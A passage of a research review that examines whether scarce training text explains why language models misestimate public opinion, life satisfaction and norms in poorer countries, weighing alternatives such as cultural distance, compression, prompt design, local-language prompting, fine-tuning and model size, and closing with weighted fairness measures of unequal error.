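
Chance adds error too, especially in small samples. Averages in the norms survey were based on a median of only 54 ratings, and the researchers estimate that about a fifth of the measured variance between societies is noise. But when they adjusted for the amount of noise in each society, the relation between error and development hardly changed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation went from −0.77 to −0.76. Random error in the survey therefore doesn't explain why less developed societies looked harder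 to predict.

Some faults have the opposite effect and hide regional error. The norms survey didn't ask about kissing in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, or about flirting in Kuwait, and one simulated survey of people's preferences excluded Morocco and Cambodia. When a test leaves out the hardest cases, the difference between well-documented and poorly documented countries can look smaller than it is.

### Why Europe is a weak test of scarcity

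Wang's narrow range of errors is weak evidence about Africa or Asia. Every country in the European Social Survey is covered by a large body of news, research and polling. If models have more than enough text about all 30 countries, comparing those countries can't show how the amount of text affects error. European web addresses account for nearly 50 times as many pages in Common Crawl as African ones, and none of Wang's countries is near the bottom of that range. The neighbors' average also depends on good surveys in nearby countries, which much of the world lacks.

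Another limitation is that Wang's models are small. In the study of scholarly references, models of about the same size did poorly on popular and obscure topics alike. So a small model may make similar errors across countries because it knows little about any of them. Wang makes no claim about larger models or about populations outside Europe.

The difference between rich and poor countries reappears when researchers study a wider range of countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared simulated and real answers to World Values Survey questions in 59 countries. They divided the countries' populations into 2,420 groups by traits such as age, sex, education and income, and found that models were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries. They also read the probability that a model gave to each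 answer instead of collecting one answer at a time, so the tendency of chat models to repeat their most likely answer can't fully explain the pattern.

Compression could still explain why errors are larger outside rich countries, if opinion in rich countries is closer to the answers that models give by default. But if models lean toward Western answers because Westerners wrote most of their training text, then the text is partly responsible for those larger errors, even if models compress their estimates for every country equally. More text about Ethiopia would help only if it made models rely less on that default.

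Factual recall gives the clearest example of missing information causing a gap between countries. In the test on World Bank statistics, a model's accuracy gap between rich and poor countries almost disappeared once it could search the web. The questions, scoring and countries stayed the same, so neither unusual values nor a faulty benchmark can explain the change. There is no comparable result for opinion estimates, where the information a model would need to look up often doesn't exist.

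## Whether wealth and internet access really stand for information

On the climate question, models tended to make larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to a lack of training text about those countries. Their explanation is right only if poorer and less connected countries have less training text about them and this shortage causes the larger errors. A regression of error on income or internet use tests neither condition, because it includes no measure of text.

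The regressions had no controls and left most of the variation in error unexplained. Adding variables would help only somewhat, because income, internet use, schooling and press freedom tend to rise together, and a regression on 125 countries can't separate their effects well.

### Income per person is a weak guide to the amount of text

Wealth and internet access are both measured per person, but a model learns from the total amount of text about a country. Luxembourg is far richer per person than India, yet India has a much larger economy and many more people who write about it.

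Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Dataset Geography*, tested which national statistics predict how often a country comes up in text. They took four collections of questions written to test computer programs, found the people, places and organizations in them, and used the public database Wikidata to link each one to one or more countries. Albert Einstein, for example, counts for both Germany and the United States. The size of a country's economy explained 51 to 56 percent of the variation in how often countries came up, and its population explained 27 to 40 percent. Income per person explained only 13 to 18 percent. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) also reports that countries with larger economies are more visible in five collections that pair images with text.

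These figures allow a rough check on the climate result. If income affects error only through the amount of text, and the relations are linear, then

r(error, income) = r(error, text) × r(text, income),

where r is the correlation between the two things in brackets. Faisal's percentages imply that r(text, income) is at most about 0.43. No correlation can exceed 1 in size, so the correlation between error and income shouldn't exceed 0.43 either. For Gemini it was −0.52. For the model with the weakest relation it was about −0.33, which would require a correlation of −0.78 between error and text. That would be a remarkably close relation for a social survey.

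Collections of test questions are much smaller than a model's training text, though, and may follow income less closely. If the true correlation between text and income were 0.7, a correlation between error and text of −0.47 to −0.74 would be enough, which is more plausible. The calculation doesn't refute the scarcity account, but the slope for Gemini is too strong for text alone to have produced it if income per person follows the amount of text as loosely as Faisal's data suggest.

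### Counting websites instead of income

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, compared models' errors about public opinion with the share of the world's websites in each language, a more direct measure of available text than wealth or internet access. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to answer 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of a given country, in a language used for the survey there, for 21 pairs of country and language. The share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, explained 44 percent of the variation in error for GPT-4o and 72 percent for GPT-4-turbo, much more than income or internet use explained in the climate study.

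Two of the exceptions also support the idea that text matters. The models did better on Kenya and India than you would expect from the very few websites in Swahili and Hindi, and Kazemi and colleagues suspect that English text about both countries made up for the shortage.

Their way of counting errors could have produced part of the relation, however. They counted an answer as wrong if it missed the survey average by at least half that average. On a scale from 1 to 10, an estimate of 3 is therefore wrong when the true average is 2, but an estimate of 5 is acceptable when the true average is 8, although it is three times as far off. Many of the survey's ethics questions ask how justifiable something such as divorce is, with 1 meaning never. Conservative countries have low averages on these questions, so small misses there count as errors. Ethics was one of three subjects, along with security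 and political culture, on which the models had clearly higher error rates for languages with few websites.

The study also used only one predictor. The largest errors were for Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, which have little text in the languages tested. All four are also poor, and Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, classes none of them as free.

### What else rises and falls with wealth

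At least four other causes could produce larger errors in poorer countries.

*Cultural distance from rich English-speaking countries.* A model that is unsure may fall back on its default answers, which are less accurate for countries whose people think differently from those defaults. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, four recent models also rated behaviors without being told which society to consider. Three models' ratings were closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. The ratings weren't unusually close to those of real Americans, so the relevant distance may be from the *model's picture* of America. Cultural distance would also help explain why GPT-3.5 answered almost at random about people in Japan, even though the country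 is well documented.

*Political regime.* Kazemi and colleagues suggest that censorship may have skewed the online text from the countries with the largest errors in their study.

Random error in the survey made little difference in the norms study, but models could still look worse in poorer countries if people there gave guarded answers or the samples missed whole groups.

Compression makes errors larger where opinion is far from the average. In the norms study, a society's distance from the average pattern of ratings correlated with the models' error at 0.41 to 0.64. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this correlation was about as strong as the link between development and error.

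The last of these could also explain a puzzling result in the study of default alignment by Liu and colleagues. They scored how closely a model's own answers to 144 questions matched those of people in 66 countries and regions, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, which fits the idea that models resemble the people who write most of their training text. But Slovakia and Mongolia were also among the countries it matched best. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model picked up indirect signals about both from regional media or text in related languages, and conclude that the amount of text isn't enough to predict alignment. Egypt has more than 30 times as many people as Mongolia, so it's hard to see how the total amount of text could favor Mongolia.

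Another result in the same study suggests a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues averaged the human answers from all the countries and compared each country with that average. Slovakia and Mongolia were even closer to the average than to DeepSeek-R1. People there seem to have fairly typical opinions, so any model with middling answers would match them well, even if it had been trained on almost nothing about either country.

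### What the prompts had already supplied

The climate regressions have a further problem. Powdthavee and Geiger gave the models eight versions of the prompt, from the country's name alone to a full set of statistics, and fitted their lines to the estimates from the fullest version. That version included the country's income per person, its score on the Human Development Index, and how many of its people were willing to pay, so a model that had never learned these facts about Guinea could read them in the prompt.

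The extra facts made two of the models less accurate. GPT-4o mini was off by 9.0 points on average when it had only the country's name, and by 13.8 when it also had the share of people willing to pay. Gemini's error rose from 13.0 to 14.9 points. A lack of text about a country can't explain an error that appears only after the prompt supplies a correct figure. These models gave that figure too much weight, so the line would slope downward if people in poor countries are more often willing to pay.

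Powdthavee and Geiger also attached the names of poor countries to the statistics of rich ones, and vice versa. Each model's average error changed by less than one point. Larger changes for individual countries may have canceled out, but the simplest reading is that the models made little use of the name once they had the statistics. If so, what they had learned about a particular country, however much or little, had little effect on their estimates. The instructions also told the models not to use any memorized statistics about climate opinion, which discouraged them from relying on the name.

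Training text could still have an indirect effect. A model could have learned from American and European writing how people's willingness to pay relates to what they believe about others, then applied that pattern to Guinea, where it doesn't hold. That error would come from misapplying a pattern rather than from a shortage of facts about Guinea. The regressions should be repeated on estimates based on the country's name alone, which would better test whether such a shortage matters.

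### Claude and Llama do worst on different continents

The preprint's supplement also charts the two best models' errors by continent. The charts appear to use the same full prompt, since the correlations shown with them are identical to that prompt's. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was lowest in Europe and highest in Asia. Llama 4 Maverick's was lowest in Europe and Africa and highest in South America.

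| If this were the main cause | Errors should be largest in | Claude (highest in Asia) | Llama (highest in South America) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little text | Africa | Poor fit | Very poor fit |
| Cultural distance | Africa and Asia | Fair fit | Poor fit |
| Political regime | Africa and Asia | Fair fit | Poor fit |
| Survey quality | The same places for both models | Can't explain the disagreement | Can't explain the disagreement |
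| Unusual opinions | Places far from the model's usual guess | Possible | Possible |

Africa was one of the two easiest continents for Llama. If scarce data explained the models' errors, it should have been the hardest for both, because it has the lowest internet use of any region and a far smaller share of Common Crawl's pages than Asia. Across all 125 countries, Llama's errors still tended to be smaller where incomes were higher, which can happen if its good results in Europe outweigh its good results in Africa.

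The disagreement between the two rankings is more informative than either ranking, because anything that is true only of the country should push both models in the same direction. Powdthavee and Geiger compared both models with the same survey, so a bad sample in Peru would have raised both models' errors there. Peru's culture and politics would also have affected both. Llama's training text may have contained an unusual amount about Africa, but nobody outside Meta can check this, and it seems unlikely when web text in general contains so little.

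Unusual opinions can explain a disagreement between models because their effect depends on where each model's guesses usually fall. Llama's guesses were 4.9 points too high on average, against 1.8 for Claude, so Llama should do worst where people are most pessimistic about others. Peru fits this pattern, since people there underestimate others' willingness by 36.7 points, well above the average. But people in Guinea underestimate it by even more, and Africa was one of Llama's best continents. Settling this would require each model's signed error by continent, but the charts show only the size of the error.

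The continents rank differently again in the norms study. After the researchers removed each society's overall offset, Africa had the largest average error for all four models, at 0.78 to 0.97 points on a five-point range, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 in the West. Without that adjustment, GPT-5.4's error was almost the same everywhere (0.91 to 0.94). So whether Africa looks hard to judge depends on the model, the subject and the scoring method, even though the amount of text about Africa stays much the same.

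### Counting the text about each country

The obvious next step is to count text directly instead of relying on proxies. No study appears to have done this for errors in opinion estimates, though the tools exist. Schwöbel and colleagues counted country names in the Pile, including alternative names such as "UK", and gave more weight to documents that appeared more often in the model's training. Researchers can now do such counts with infini-gram, a searchable index of very large text collections. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used it to count phrases in the Pile, which has 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and in Dolma, which has 2.6 trillion. According to the paper, Dolma only approximates the text used to train OLMo 2.

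*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B had memorized more foods and clothes for cultures that appear in more of its training documents. A repeat with a newer version of the model gave the same result, but it covered only ten cultures. These were chosen from the two extremes, which makes a relation look stronger than it is.

The best example to follow for the test is *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024), in which Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi had five language models write stories and travel advice for places in 190 countries. They then calculated how each feature of the writing correlated with mention counts and with income per person.

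| Feature of the writing | Correlation with income per person | Correlation with mentions in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive travel advice | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Distinctive stories | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Stories that show hardship | −0.38 to −0.54 | −0.13 to −0.20 |

For all five models, the distinctiveness of the writing correlated more strongly with mentions than with income, while hardship correlated more strongly with income. So income and the amount of text about a place aren't interchangeable, and which matters more depends on the task. Models seem to need text about a place to produce local detail. The hardship in their stories may reflect harder lives in poor countries, or it may reflect how people write about those countries. Estimates of life satisfaction could easily resemble the stories of hardship more than the travel advice, and so correlate more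 strongly with income than with mentions.

A version for public opinion would use an open model and an open collection of text, ask for estimates with only the country's name in the prompt, and fit something like

error = a + b₁ log(text) + b₂ log(income) + b₃ |s − c| + u,

where s is the survey result, c is the average over all countries, and u is whatever is left over. The third term allows for unusual opinions. If scarcity is the main cause, b₁ should be clearly negative and b₂ close to zero.

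Most of the evidence would come from countries whose wealth doesn't match the amount of text about them. Luxembourg is rich but has relatively few mentions in OLMo-2's training text, while India is much poorer and mentioned much more. Once the third term has allowed for how unusual each country's opinions are, the model should do better on India than on Luxembourg if the amount of text matters, and worse if the cause is something else that comes with wealth. Afghanistan would be a less useful case because foreign reporters covering a war wrote much of the text about it, so a large error there could come from skew in that text.

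A plain search for country names would overcount Georgia, which is also an American state, and Jordan, which is also a common name. Linking names to a database, as Faisal and colleagues did, would catch many of these mistakes. Counting passages that mention both the country and the subject of the question would be better still, since models learn facts from text that connects the two. The hardest part may be finding enough countries. Few rich places have little written about them, and most of those that do are small and often missing from international surveys.

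## Whether more information, local language or stronger models close the gap

Comparing countries can't easily separate the effect of scarce text from the effects of wealth or culture, because all three vary together. An experiment can keep the countries the same and change the information the model receives. If missing information causes the error, supplying it should reduce the error most in the countries where the error is largest.

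That prediction is less decisive than it sounds, because any useful information helps most where the model was most wrong, whatever caused the error. Suppose true support is 80 percent in one country and 52 percent in another, and a model guesses 50 percent for both. Telling it the true figures removes 30 points of error in the first country and 2 in the second, even if the model had learned both figures in training and failed to use them.

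Two other outcomes are more informative. If a model's error stays large even when it has the relevant facts, a lack of facts wasn't the main problem. If its error shrinks without new information about the country, the model probably already had information that its earlier answers didn't reflect.

### Adding facts about each country

In the climate study, Powdthavee and Geiger first gave the models only the country's name, then added facts in stages. Age, education, religion, income, inequality and temperature made little difference to the two best models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick. This is weak evidence about scarcity, because most of those facts don't predict the survey answer either. The one that clearly does is the share of people who say they would give up 1 percent of their income.

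| Average error in percentage points | Country name only | Name and share willing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.56 | 5.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.12 | 5.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.99 | 13.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.89 |
| Survey average given for every country | 5.44 | 5.44 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini relied on the true figure too heavily, so their errors favor the explanation based on how models guess.

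The results for Claude and Llama are closer to what we would expect if missing information caused the errors. But even with the share in the prompt, their estimates were barely more accurate than using the survey average for every country, and with only the name they were less accurate. Part of their gain may therefore come from estimating the overall level better rather than from knowing more about each country. At least for Claude, this can't explain the whole gain, because its estimates had almost no correlation with the survey when the prompt left out the share.

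Powdthavee and Geiger also gave the models false figures, stating that 75 percent were willing to pay in countries where the true share was low and 15 percent where it was high. GPT-4o mini's average error rose by 5.3 points, but Claude's rose by only 0.8, which could be chance. Removing the figure from the full prompt had raised Claude's error more, by 1.5 points. These changes are hard to interpret because average error ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low, so one that moves from 5 points too high to 6 points too low counts as only one point worse.

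All these gains and losses are averages over 125 countries, so they don't show whether Guinea gained more than Germany. Someone could check by taking each country's error with the name alone, subtracting its error with the share added, and comparing the difference with internet use. That would test scarcity more directly than the original regressions did.

A smaller test about the United States, which is well documented, suggests that plentiful text doesn't guarantee small errors. The models estimated how much support Americans think there is for 24 climate policies, such as a carbon tax. Claude was off by 8.3 points on average and GPT-4o mini by 17.0, both more than in the worldwide test, while Llama was off by 3.7. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

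### Telling Claude one fact about Africa

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried a much lighter intervention in their life-satisfaction study. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions, adjusted for people's traits, had put satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe at or above the US level, although people in all four countries report much lower satisfaction than Americans do. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that sub-Saharan countries tend to report lower average satisfaction than many other regions, without giving numbers or naming any country.

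They then compared Claude's predictions with and without the sentence for 1,000 people in each of 14 countries. These were the four African countries, five in Latin America, where models tend to guess too low, and Canada, Germany, Japan, Myanmar and the United States.

When given the sentence, Claude put all four African countries clearly below the United States. Its error for these countries, which had been the largest of the three groups, fell substantially. But its guesses were still too high, perhaps because the sentence indicated that the figures should be lower but not by how much.

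The result fits the scarcity account, since the largest error shrank after a fact was added, but it fits the guessing account equally well. Claude may have learned from its training text that Ethiopians report low satisfaction and still kept its guess near 7 until the prompt stated it. Adding a false sentence to the prompt would help to distinguish the two accounts. If Claude had lowered its guesses just as readily after reading that satisfaction is unusually low in Canada, the experiment would show mainly that Claude follows hints.

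The sentence also changed predictions for the Latin American countries and the other five, none of which it mentioned. Claude also appeared to change how much weight it gave to traits such as income and health. A correction for one region can therefore disturb estimates elsewhere, so anyone who uses this method would have to recheck every country. The researchers chose Claude for this test because it had been the most cautious of the four models in extending invented findings to new cases, so the others might have applied the correction more widely.

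### Letting a model search

Web search nearly closed one model's accuracy gap between rich and poor countries on World Bank statistics, but those figures are in public tables. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* tests a harder case, in which the answer may be hard to find or missing from the source.

The researchers collected 600 statements from the news, 100 from each of six regions, half true and half false. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B labeled each one true, false or unclear, first from the statement alone, then with a Wikipedia lookup tool, and finally with the full text of the article that showed whether the statement was true. The next table gives the percentage of correct labels. "North" means North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and "South" means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

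| Model | Statement only (North / South) | With Wikipedia (North / South) | With the right article (North / South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 / 55.3 | 42.3 / 23.3 | 99.7 / 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 / 77.7 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 99.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 72.0 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

Access to Wikipedia widened Claude's gap from 14 points to 29. It widened Llama's slightly and left GPT-4o's at about 19. Claude's accuracy on statements from Africa fell from 66 percent to 24.

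These numbers overstate the models' errors because they count "unclear" as a wrong answer. GPT-4o called 184 statements unclear without Wikipedia and 396 with it. When it answered true or false, it was right 94 percent of the time without Wikipedia and 97 percent with it. Claude was right 92 percent of the time in both cases. Searching made both models answer "unclear" more often, but it didn't make their true-or-false answers less accurate.

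One of the false claims, about quotes in which Vladimir Putin supposedly criticized the lifestyle of rich Africans, shows why. GPT-4o opened Putin's Wikipedia page, tried two section headings that didn't exist, read the section on public image, and answered "false". The answer was correct, but an encyclopedia was unlikely to settle whether a quote circulating in Africa was genuine.

For facts, this supports the scarcity account. The gap almost closed when the models had the right document, and it stayed or grew when they had to rely on a general source with little coverage of some regions. However, the near-perfect scores came from tests where the supplied article was often a published fact-check, so the models only had to read the verdict.

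The equivalent for public opinion would be to give the model the poll. That should work very well where a recent poll exists, but an estimate is then unnecessary. Where none exists, a search will return the same foreign news and scattered remarks that the model learned from. A prompt that requires a single number also prevents the model from answering "unclear", which is the one sensible thing that GPT-4o and Claude did when their search found nothing.

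### Training on other countries' survey answers

A developer can also train a model further on survey results. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did this with seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt named a country and gave a question from the World Values Survey with its answer options. The training adjusted the model to reduce

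loss = Σ p × log(p / q), summed over the answer options,

where p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the probability that the model gave it. The loss is zero when the two match exactly.

The models were trained on 150 questions in 46 countries, none of them in Africa. Cao and colleagues then tested them on eight African countries, among others, and on new questions about politics and society. They also ran every test with a randomly chosen country's name in place of the right one. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

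| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country name | After training, right country name |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| The 46 training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

On familiar questions, training raised the score for African countries by 0.231, and 0.176 of that gain, about three quarters, remained when the prompt named a different country. The proportion was even higher for new questions. In all seven models, more than half of the gain on familiar questions in African countries did not depend on the country named. The models had mainly learned how people's answers to a survey question tend to spread out, which is roughly the same everywhere.

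The rest of the gain came from Llama making better use of the country's name. On familiar questions in African countries, giving the right name instead of a wrong one improved predictions by 0.024 before training and 0.055 afterwards. The training data contained no African survey results, so Llama must either have already learned something about these countries that it hadn't been using, or have learned how answers differ among countries such as Jordan and Indonesia and applied that to Egypt. Either way, the improvement didn't require more text about Africa, which counts against scarcity as the only cause.

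By this score, Llama did about as well on new questions for African countries as for the 46 training countries, both before and after training. A second measure, which accounts for how far apart the answer options are, put African countries slightly behind after training. Ethiopia was one of the worst-judged countries in the life-satisfaction study, but it was among the best in Africa when Cao and colleagues checked whether trained models could pick the most common answer to a familiar question. Accuracy dropped sharply on new questions, especially for Egypt and Tunisia, which are richer and better connected than Ethiopia.

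The 46 training countries include both rich and poor ones, so this is not a clean comparison between the two. The models are also small, which can hide a gap. Training did not eliminate compression, since the trained models' predictions still varied less from country to country than the survey's results do. Llama 3 8B Instruct's predictions varied less after training than before. Accuracy still improved, which suggests that some of the model's earlier variation was wrong.

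### Detailed profiles of European voters

A detailed description of a country's people might make up for a model's lack of information about the country. *United in Diversity* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 2024 European Parliament elections. An election result is a useful benchmark because guarded answers to interviewers can't distort it, and because in June 2024 the result was not yet in any model's training text.

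The study used data on about 26,000 eligible voters in all 27 EU member states from a mid-2023 survey. Each prompt listed the parties and described one person by age, sex, education, work, class and type of town. It also gave the person's interest in politics, position between left and right, and views of the European Union. GPT-4 Turbo then predicted whether the person would vote, and for whom.

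It predicted an average turnout of 83 percent, but the actual average was 49 percent. It correctly predicted the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and its errors in party vote shares averaged between 7 and 15 percentage points.

The turnout error was smallest in countries where many people vote, as it would be if the model predicted that nearly everyone votes in every country. Actual turnout varied more between countries than the predictions did. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions also did not visibly reflect compulsory voting, which a few member states have. The training data of any large model surely covers compulsory voting in Belgium, so GPT-4 Turbo almost certainly had this information but did not use it.

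Some of the overestimate may come from the sample instead of the model. People who agree to answer a long survey about politics are probably more likely to vote than people who refuse, and weighting by age or education can't fully correct for that.

The vote shares are better evidence for scarcity. GPT-4 Turbo predicted them better in Western countries with widely spoken languages than in Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Overestimating turnout can't easily explain errors in the parties' shares. But parties split, merge and rename themselves more often in some countries, which would make those elections hard for anyone to predict. Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout even more and again did worst in Eastern Europe. Mistral 7B often failed to give a usable answer.

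Personal detail did help. The predictions became worse still when the researchers removed people's political attitudes and kept only facts such as age and education. In Wang's experiment with country labels, by contrast, extra personal detail brought no consistent benefit. Both results can be right, because votes follow a person's position between left and right much more closely than answers about health or trust do. The finding isn't encouraging for poorly documented countries because, as von der Heyde and colleagues point out, the method needs detailed attitudes, which only another survey can provide.

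### Prompts in the local language

Much of what people write about their own country is in their own language. If a model doesn't draw on that text when prompted in English, prompting it in the local language should improve its estimates of public opinion, especially for countries that are rarely written about in English.

The election study gives little support to the idea that using the local language helps. In the countries where the researchers tried both English and a local language, turnout predictions were worse in the local language, except in Poland, where they were bad in both languages. English gave better predictions of party shares in Germany and Sweden and slightly worse ones in France and Poland.

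*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports a much larger test, which simulated the Global Preference Survey. The real survey measures six traits: patience, altruism, trust, willingness to take risks, readiness to return favors and readiness to punish unfairness. The researchers described about 70,000 of its respondents in 74 countries to seven models, in 42 languages. They also ran GPT-4o mini entirely in English, so that its two sets of results could be compared directly. The table counts the countries in which people with higher simulated scores also tended to have higher real ones.

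| Trait | GPT-4o mini, local language | GPT-4o mini, English |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 72 | 74 |
| Patience | 70 | 73 |
| Punishing unfairness | 65 | 73 |
| Returning favors | 65 | 61 |
| Altruism | 68 | 71 |
| Trust | 62 | 27 |

Local languages helped a great deal with trust and a little with returning favors. English did better on the other four traits, sometimes only slightly. On trust, English did worse than chance, which would make about 37 of the 74 countries come out positive.

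The comparison is flawed because a programming error affected the local-language run of GPT-4o mini but not the English one. Whenever the model answered 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, the program treated the answer as missing and repeated the question until it got a different answer. The error could matter most for trust, which the study measures with a single question on such a scale, but how much of the advantage it produced is unknown.

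English did better than local languages at reproducing differences between countries. The researchers checked whether the simulated answers reproduced 35 relationships that economists had found in the real survey, such as that people in richer countries are more patient. GPT-4o mini reproduced one of them in local languages and seven in English. The real correlation between patience and income per person is 0.63, compared with −0.03 in the local-language run and 0.25 in the English one. One plausible reason is that each language shifts the model's answers in its own way, for example by making "very willing" sound stronger or weaker. Such shifts don't affect comparisons within a country whose respondents all get the same language, but they distort comparisons across countries.

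The study also left out some of the hardest cases. It dropped Morocco because the translation software didn't cover Moroccan Arabic, and Cambodia because GPT-3.5 gave too many unusable answers in a trial run. In each remaining country, it simulated only people who had been interviewed for the real survey in the most common language there. The final comparison covers 288 of 1,000 respondents in Rwanda and 316 of 1,000 in South Africa, but everyone in Italy and Brazil. Local text is probably scarcest for speakers of smaller languages, so the results may overstate the models' accuracy in the countries where that scarcity should reduce it.

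Even so, errors in the country averages were larger in poorer countries with weaker digital networks, but had no clear relation to population or the number of internet users. This is some evidence against the idea that the total amount of text matters, because a country's total should depend heavily on how many people are online and writing. The pattern fits better with an effect of some other feature of rich countries, such as a culture closer to the models' default answers.

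Smaller studies also found that using the local language doesn't generally close the gap. Song, Liu and Dixit (2025) used models to simulate how people in Nanjing and Hong Kong choose between risky options, and found that prompts in Chinese moved the models' choices further from the real ones than prompts in English did. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments changed with the language, but the changes didn't reproduce the differences between countries. Its judgments still fitted Western, rich and democratic countries best. When Cao and colleagues trained and tested Llama 3 on a Chinese version of the World Values Survey, its average score was almost the same as in English (0.816 and 0.823).

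These results rule out the idea that a model already has the missing knowledge and only needs to be prompted in the right language. Local text may still be useful, but a model may have too little of it to learn from, in which case changing the language of the prompt can't help. Where there is plenty of text, as in Chinese, it may be skewed.

### Larger models

Larger models are better on average. On SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Hu and colleagues, scores rise by a similar amount each time model size doubles. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored −12.0, which is worse than predicting an even split across all options. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 23.8, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 27.6.

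Knowledge seems to matter more than calculation. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Letting models reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without extended reasoning and 39.5 with it, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned for longer. If the models had the relevant facts and only needed to think them through, longer reasoning should have helped more, so this is some of the better evidence that missing information is to blame.

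Hu and colleagues also found that the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The gain shrank as opinion became more divided, and on the most divided questions the training lowered scores. For a yes-or-no question, the change from gain to loss comes at a split of roughly 76 to 24. A country where opinion is evenly split would therefore look harder to judge than one with a broad consensus, however much people had written about either.

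Religion could add to this. The best models scored about 10 points lower on SimBench when predicting the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice than when predicting those of everyone, but only about 1 point lower for men or women. If models misjudge very religious people everywhere, their errors will be larger in very religious countries, many of which are poor. The researchers picked these questions because groups disagree on them, so the figures probably overstate the problem for surveys in general.

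SimBench draws on people in more than 130 countries, but all its questions are in English and its headline scores pool every country, so a higher score doesn't mean a smaller gap between countries. Research on geographical knowledge has found that a larger model can make smaller errors everywhere even as those errors become more unequal.

### Newer models

Newer models don't always do better at telling countries apart. In the simulated Global Preference Survey, GPT-4o reproduced 13 of the 35 known relationships between countries, compared with 4 for the older GPT-3.5. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced 5, fewer than the 9 its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reproduced. GPT-3.5's simulated trust scores rose with people's real ones in 63 of 74 countries, but GPT-4o's did so in only 16.

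The models of 2026 are much more capable than any of these. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another American's choice did. That is impressive, but a model can do this just by knowing what most Americans want, the subject on which its training text is richest. If 70 percent of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will match a random person 70 percent of the time, while two random people will match each other only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

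The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies is a harder test, and its results for recent models are less encouraging. In Africa, Asia, Latin America and the West, GPT-5.4 reproduced less of the real difference between societies than the older GPT-5 did. GPT-5.4 is generally the stronger model, and it almost certainly didn't learn from less text about all four regions, so the way it turns what it learned into a number must have changed. A developer could presumably change it in the other direction.

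## What makes unequal error between populations unfair

A model can be less accurate about one country than another without treating anyone unfairly. Opinion in some countries is hard to predict by any method, and an error that nobody acts on may do no harm. Whether unequal error is unfair depends on which of at least four things fairness requires. It might require a model to be equally accurate about every population. It might require that the model not regularly err in one direction for some populations, such as by making poor countries look happier than they are. It might require the model to rank countries correctly when money depends on the ranking. It might also require that people have a say in how others describe them, which even a perfectly accurate model can't give them.

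### Equal accuracy, direction and weights

The first two requirements are easy to write as formulas. For a group of countries, such as a continent, let w be the weight that each country gets. With m as the model's estimate and s as the survey result,

average size of error = Σ w|m − s| / Σ w

average direction of error = Σ w(m − s) / Σ w.

Equal accuracy requires the same size of error for every group, and having no consistent lean requires a direction close to zero for each. If each country counts once, w is 1 and the formulas give the mean absolute error and the mean signed error. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) uses the unweighted formula for direction to compare groups of Americans, and leaves out groups with fewer than five simulated people.

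The weights can also be populations, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two regions each have one country of 90 million people and two countries of 5 million.

| | Error in the large country | Error in each small country | Average size, by country | Average size, by population | Average direction, by country | Average direction, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | −4 | +13 | 10 | 4.9 | +7.3 | −2.3 |
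| Region 2 | +9 | −3 | 5 | 8.4 | +1 | +7.8 |

The model is twice as inaccurate about Region 1 as about Region 2 if each country counts equally, but more inaccurate about Region 2 if each person counts equally. It overrates Region 1 under the first weighting and underrates it under the second.

Weighting every country equally makes sense when each country gets a separate decision, such as a grant, but it gives a resident of Luxembourg about two thousand times the influence of a resident of India. Weighting countries by population avoids that, but errors about small nations then barely affect the overall measure. A similar problem arises when developers train models on survey answers. Lin, Jiang and colleagues point out in *SAFO* that training to reduce the average error often neglects minority groups, because they contribute little to that average.

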